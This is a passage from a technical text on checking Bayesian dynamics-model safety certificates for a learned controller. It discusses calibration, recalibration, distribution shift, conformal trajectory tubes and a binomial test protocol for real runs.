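One-step coverage is the share of real transitions that land inside the model's predicted interval. A 90 per cent interval should contain the next state about nine times in ten. Trajectory coverage is the share of real runs that stay inside a predicted tube at every step. The third property concerns the certified event, success. Among cases certified at 0.9 or more, at least 90 per cent should succeed on the real system. The success rate can be higher because $K$ is a lower bound. Users of a certificate need this third property, but most published tests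 measure one-step coverage.

Good one-step coverage does not guarantee good trajectory coverage. Take the drift example with noise, $x_{k+1} = x_k + w + v_k$, where the noise and the posterior for $w$ both have a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the real machine has $w = 0.1$, one standard deviation from the posterior mean of 0. The predicted 90 per cent interval for one step extends 0.23 to each side and contains 91 per cent of this machine's transitions, so the model passes. With weights redrawn at every step, the 90 per cent interval for step 25 extends 1.16 to each side. By then the machine is at about 2.5, and only 0.4 per cent of its runs end inside the interval. (With weights fixed per trajectory, the interval extends 4.2 to each side and contains almost all of them.)

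A stricter one-step test would catch this machine, since its next state falls below the predicted median only 16 per cent of the time. The test could still miss a drift that is 0.1 in the upper half of a table and −0.1 in the lower half. Averaged over the whole table, the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile is within about two percentage points of its target, but a run that stays in one half still accumulates the full error.

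Average coverage can also be correct when the intervals are unreliable in a dangerous region. Suppose 95 per cent of the test transitions come from open parts of the table, where the 90 per cent intervals contain 92 per cent of outcomes. The other 5 per cent come from near the obstacles, where the intervals contain only 52 per cent, yet overall coverage is exactly 90 per cent.

Certifying only the states with a high predicted success probability can select those where the model is overconfident. Suppose the real success probability is 0.85 from every starting state, but the model predicts 0.95 for half of them and 0.75 for the other half. Its predictions are right on average, but only 85 per cent of the cases with a predicted probability of 0.9 or more succeed.

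A calibrated dynamics model can still give the wrong probability of a safe run, even though Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) prove in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a controller has the same value under any calibrated model as under the true dynamics. Their value is a sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the states that the controller visits in the long run. That average depends only on how often the system is in each state, whereas the probability of a safe run also depends on the order of the states. If a machine becomes unsafe at exactly every tenth step, a constant forecast of 10 per cent is calibrated and gives the right long-run average. But it gives ten safe steps in a row a probability of 0.35, when the true probability is zero.

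### When a belief matches a frequency

Even an exact posterior gives only a degree of belief about one machine, which can match a frequency only across many machines. It does so under the following conditions. Nature draws the true weights from the prior, the data follow the assumed noise model, the posterior is exact, and the machine keeps the same weights during the run. Then $P_{\text{traj}}$ is by definition the probability of success given the data. Among all machines whose data lead to $P_{\text{traj}} = 0.9$, 90 per cent succeed. For any $K$ that is a valid lower bound on $P_{\text{traj}}$, it follows that

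$$\Pr\big[\text{success} \mid K \ge 0.9\big] \ge 0.9.$$

This holds even if someone searched for the controller with the highest bound, because the search used only data that the posterior already takes into account. Such a search can exploit the model on average only if the prior or noise model is wrong, the posterior is inexact, or $K$ exceeds $P_{\text{traj}}$.

In practice, at least one of these is usually present. The prior would have to describe how real machines differ from each other, and nobody chooses independent Gaussians over 554 weights to match how pucks vary. In the noise-free drift example, a posterior for $w$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02 gives a probability of 0.977 that the state stays below 1 for 25 steps. If $w$ actually has a standard deviation of 0.04 across the machines that produce such data, only 84 per cent of them stay safe. The model class would also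 have to contain the true dynamics.

A less demanding argument works for a single machine. If the model class contains the true dynamics and the prior doesn't exclude them, enough data from everywhere the controller takes the machine will concentrate the posterior around the truth. The remaining uncertainty comes from noise, so the probability of success is a frequency over repeated runs.

### Recalibrating predictions

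Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, start from the observation that a Bayesian 90 per cent interval often fails to contain 90 per cent of outcomes. Let $F_x$ be the predicted cumulative distribution for input $x$. They call a model calibrated if

$$\Pr\big[\,y \le F_x^{-1}(p)\,\big] = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

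One can recalibrate a model by counting how often real outcomes fall below each predicted quantile, fitting an increasing curve $R$ to those frequencies, and replacing the predicted cumulative distribution $F_x$ with $R(F_x)$. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95 per cent quantile, that point becomes the 80 per cent quantile.

They tested recalibration on eight small data sets, holding out 25 per cent of each and averaging over five random splits. Their calibration error adds up the squared differences between stated and observed frequencies. Recalibration lowered this error for a dropout network on all eight sets, from an average of 0.125 to 0.030. Ensembles of five networks without recalibration averaged 0.126. Recalibration slightly raised the error of Bayesian linear regression on two sets.

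*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) exposed a weakness of this definition. The paper assigns random uncertainties, unrelated to the actual errors, to an object detector's predictions, and the method of Kuleshov and colleagues calibrates them almost perfectly. A model can therefore meet the definition even if its uncertainties don't indicate where it is likely to be wrong. Kuleshov and colleagues themselves note that a useful forecast needs narrow intervals as well as calibration.

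Malik and colleagues applied recalibration to dynamics models. In one experiment, a controller ordered stock for a supermarket chain's 100 best-selling items, using a dropout network to forecast demand. Recalibration reduced stockouts from 5.4 to 2.8 per cent of units shipped but raised waste from 1.0 to 2.2 per cent. The combined total fell by 18 per cent according to the paper's table, but by 14 per cent according to its text. In another experiment, they recalibrated an ensemble after every trial, using a separate set of transitions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the controller needed about half as many interactions as the previous best method.

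These older results show that better-calibrated one-step predictions can improve planning. They provide little evidence about certificates, because both studies measured reward and neither compared the predicted probability of a safe run with how often runs were actually safe. Malik and colleagues also point out that a badly calibrated model can still be effective if it ranks the actions correctly, but correct ranking is not enough for a certificate, which depends on the probability itself.

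### Inputs unlike the training data

A recalibration curve fitted on one set of inputs may not hold for others. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using classifiers of images, text and online advertisements. They distorted the larger image sets in 16 ways, each at five intensities. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a classifier on held-out data, worked well on ordinary test images, but its calibration error rose significantly as the distortion increased. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When trained on handwritten digits, most methods made confident predictions even for images from a different data set.

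More accurate Bayesian inference doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier fitted with HMC that was over 5 per cent more accurate than an ordinary network on normal test images. On heavily pixelated images, it was 44 per cent accurate, while the ordinary network was 69 per cent accurate.

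They trace this to weights that the training data don't constrain, like $w_2$ in the earlier two-weight example. If an input is zero in every training example but nonzero at test time, the network multiplies it by weights drawn at random from the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero, so the network ignores the input. The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy an exact linear relation.

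The two methods could rank in the opposite order for a certificate. Random weights spread out the predictions, which usually lowers the bound. If all members of an ensemble ignore an untested input, they agree about its effect, and the bound can be high even if the input matters. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps the untested weights small, which improved accuracy on shifted images. Using the same prior in a dynamics model would mean assuming that the untested input has little effect, and that assumption would need support from physics.

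Both studies concern classifiers, and newer models may rank differently. But their main warning, that good calibration on familiar inputs is no evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones, applies regardless of architecture.

### Epistemic uncertainty that is too small

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) examines epistemic uncertainty separately and reports finding no earlier work on its calibration, despite a large literature on the calibration of predictions as a whole. One reason is that nobody observes the true epistemic uncertainty, so estimates can't be compared with it directly. One can still check whether an estimate changes in the expected direction.

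Epistemic uncertainty should grow when the network is larger, because it can represent more functions, and when the data set is smaller, because the data rule out fewer functions. In the experiments of *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), it often failed to do so and instead collapsed in large networks, sometimes even with little training data. This happened with both ensembles and dropout, on handwritten digits and small photographs. Enlarging the network could therefore raise the certified level of safety without any new evidence about the plant. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes a modified training loss that restored the expected behaviour in ensembles of classifiers without making their predictions less accurate or less calibrated.

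*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It compares them with the bootstrap, which also varies the training data, and separates the effect of the data from the effect of random initial weights and data order. Ensembles capture only the second effect, but it appeared to be the larger one. Neither effect includes errors that recur every time the model is trained.

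*Position* (2025) shows on synthetic data that a deep ensemble overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated the epistemic uncertainty when the model was systematically biased. The total uncertainty for one step can still look reasonable, but the split matters over a run because a constant bias accumulates while independent noise largely cancels. The safety filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues assumes that bias is negligible wherever the ensemble's members agree, and this example shows how that assumption can fail.

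### A new controller visits different states

Synthesis creates such a shift deliberately, because the old controller determined which states and actions are in the data and the new one leads to different ones. In the example with poor coverage near the obstacles, suppose the new controller takes tighter routes and spends 40 per cent of its steps near them, up from 5 per cent. One-step coverage then falls from 90 to 76 per cent, although neither the model nor the table has changed.

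One can estimate coverage under the new controller by reweighting the old data. Transitions near the obstacles would count eight times as much as before, because the new controller goes there eight times as often. This requires some old data from every region the new controller visits, and the estimate is unreliable if it depends heavily on a few transitions.

The actions can shift even if the states don't. If all the data came from one controller whose push is a linear function of the puck's state, the network's inputs would satisfy the kind of linear relation that Izmailov and colleagues warn about. The network could not learn the push's effect separately from the state's, and a new controller would break the relation. Wicker and colleagues began with random state-action pairs, which avoids an exact relation. But they did not update the model after synthesis, so its calibration under the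 new controllers remains untested.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibrating a dynamics model for a certificate requires held-out transitions from the controller being certified. With enough independent transitions, the recalibrated intervals have the right one-step coverage on average. The method treats each state coordinate separately, and Malik and colleagues call exact recalibration intractable when the coordinates depend on each other. It also does not remove errors that persist along a trajectory, as on the table with two opposite drifts.

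The recalibrated distribution no longer comes from a posterior over weights. The backward recursion would still work, since it accepts any next-state distribution that depends only on the current state and action. But Algorithm 1 would need a new bounding step, because it bounds weights and noise separately. The result would be a valid bound for the recalibrated process, but not a Bayesian certificate in the strict sense. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach mixes Bayesian ideas with frequentist ones, which define probability by observed frequencies.

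A simpler repair is to widen the posterior or raise $\sigma$ until the held-out coverage matches the nominal level. Algorithm 1 then applies unchanged, and the certificate holds for the adjusted distribution. One should report the adjustment, because it does not come from Bayes' rule.

### Conformal prediction on whole trajectories

Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on fresh data and uses them to set the width of its predictions, without assuming the model is right. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole trajectories. The paper's method, ReCORS, learns a single deterministic network, predicts each trajectory from its starting state and compares the prediction with what the system did.

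The basic version scores each of $n$ calibration cases by its prediction error. The threshold is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counted from the smallest. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is at most the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For 1,000 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 901st smallest score.

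A trajectory has one error per step. One option is to divide $\alpha$ among the steps. With 50 steps, each gets 0.002, so the threshold at each step is the second-largest of 1,000 errors. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 trajectories would no longer be enough. The other option is to score each trajectory by its largest weighted error over all steps. Ma and colleagues use 100 of their 1,000 trajectories to choose the weights and the rest to set the threshold. In their experiments, the two options gave almost the same results.

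Either way, the result is a tube around the predicted path that contains the whole real trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Errors that build up along a run widen the tube, so this method accounts for persistent errors.

To turn the tube into a safety probability, ReCORS draws $N = 2{,}000$ further starting states and counts the share $\hat{x}$ whose tubes avoid every unsafe state. The theorem then gives

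$$P_{\text{safe}} \ge \left(\hat{x} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound cannot exceed 0.83, even if all 2,000 tubes are safe. A certificate of 0.9 would require smaller values.

The theorem assumes that the coverage holds for every fixed starting state, but the basic conformal guarantee holds only on average over starting states. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the 10 per cent of runs that leave their tubes could all begin at states that passed the check. The correct calculation therefore subtracts $\alpha$ from the fraction of tubes that are safe, instead of multiplying that fraction by $1-\alpha$. This lowers the result only from 0.873 to 0.870 if 97 per cent of the tubes are safe, but from 0.45 to 0.40 if half are.

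Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven simulated settings and compared it with five other learning methods. On the cart-pole, ReCORS gave a high safety probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Some of them did as well as ReCORS on the drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place.

The guarantee is about how often the tube contains trajectories of the system that produced the calibration data, and it doesn't depend on a posterior. One could still use a BNN by dividing each error by the standard deviation that the BNN predicts, which would make the tube wider where the BNN is less certain. The conformal guarantee of average coverage would hold even if the posterior were wrong, but it would not be a Bayesian certificate.

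The coverage guarantee holds only if the new runs use the same controller and distribution of starting states as the calibration runs, and the machine has not changed. ReCORS refits its dynamics model to data from each new controller during training, and the final calibration likewise needs runs from the final controller. Liu and colleagues also warn that coverage can be adequate on average but poor in a small, dangerous region.

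Someone with 1,000 real runs of the final controller could also just count the failures. If all 1,000 succeed, the success rate is at least 0.995 with 99 per cent confidence, which is much better than 0.83. Tubes are still useful because one can record the calibration runs on an empty table and then check the tubes against any layout of obstacles, provided the controller reacts only to the puck's own state.

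### A test protocol for one controller

Counting successful runs on the real system tests the certified event directly, without a model. It estimates the success rate, with a stated confidence, for one machine and one distribution of starting states. The certificate remains Bayesian, and the count is outside evidence for or against it.

Suppose the certificate gives $K \ge 0.9$ for a set of starting cells. The aim is to show with 99 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of real runs from these cells succeed. The binomial distribution gives several possible plans:

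| Real runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true success rate is 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 | 26% |
| 81 | 2 | 56% |
| 127 | 5 | 82% |
| 197 | 10 | 96% |

All four plans give the same guarantee, but the cheapest one would reject most good controllers. The protocol below uses 197 runs.

1. Write down the posterior, the controller, $\sigma$, $\eta$, the horizon, the goal and unsafe sets, and the value of $K$ for every cell. Fix the number of runs and the permitted failures before starting.
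2. Make 20 supervised pilot runs with the final controller, which give up to 1,000 transitions. Check one-step coverage separately in open areas, near obstacles and where training data were sparse. Also check the average signed error in each area. In the drift example, where $w = 0.1$, a single run of 50 steps would reveal the bias, because the average error would be 0.1 with a standard error of 0.014.
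3. Simulate a 90 per cent tube for each pilot run, once with weights fixed per trajectory and once with weights redrawn at every step. If the tubes are calibrated, about two of the 20 runs should leave them, and six or more would do so only about 1 per cent of the time. If the runs stay in the first kind of tube but leave the second, the errors persist in time and $K$ may be too high.
4. If a pilot check fails, collect more data, refit the model and compute a new certificate. Don't include the pilot runs in the final count.
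5. Make 197 runs from starting states drawn at random from the certified cells. Make another 197 from certified cells whose routes pass close to obstacles or through sparsely recorded states, so that a good average can't hide failures there.

Including the pilot, this takes 414 real runs. If a collision would damage the machine, one can leave out the physical obstacles and record a failure whenever the puck enters the space they would occupy.

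A group passes if it has at most ten failures. If both groups pass, both success rates are at least 0.9, with a joint confidence of at least 98 per cent. This supports the certificate for these conditions but doesn't prove that the model is accurate, because a very conservative bound can hold even when the model error is large. If a group has 31 or more failures, the test rejects a success rate of 0.9 at the 1 per cent level, and the certificate has failed for that group. If it has between 11 and 30, the result is inconclusive, and another attempt needs a new plan and new runs.

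All 394 final runs test one machine. Repeated runs on one puck share the same mass and friction, so a claim about a production series needs a random sample of machines. With one run on each of 197 machines, the same limit of ten failures applies to the whole series. If every machine learns its own model, each also needs its own data, posterior and certificate, and the test then measures how often the whole procedure leads to success.
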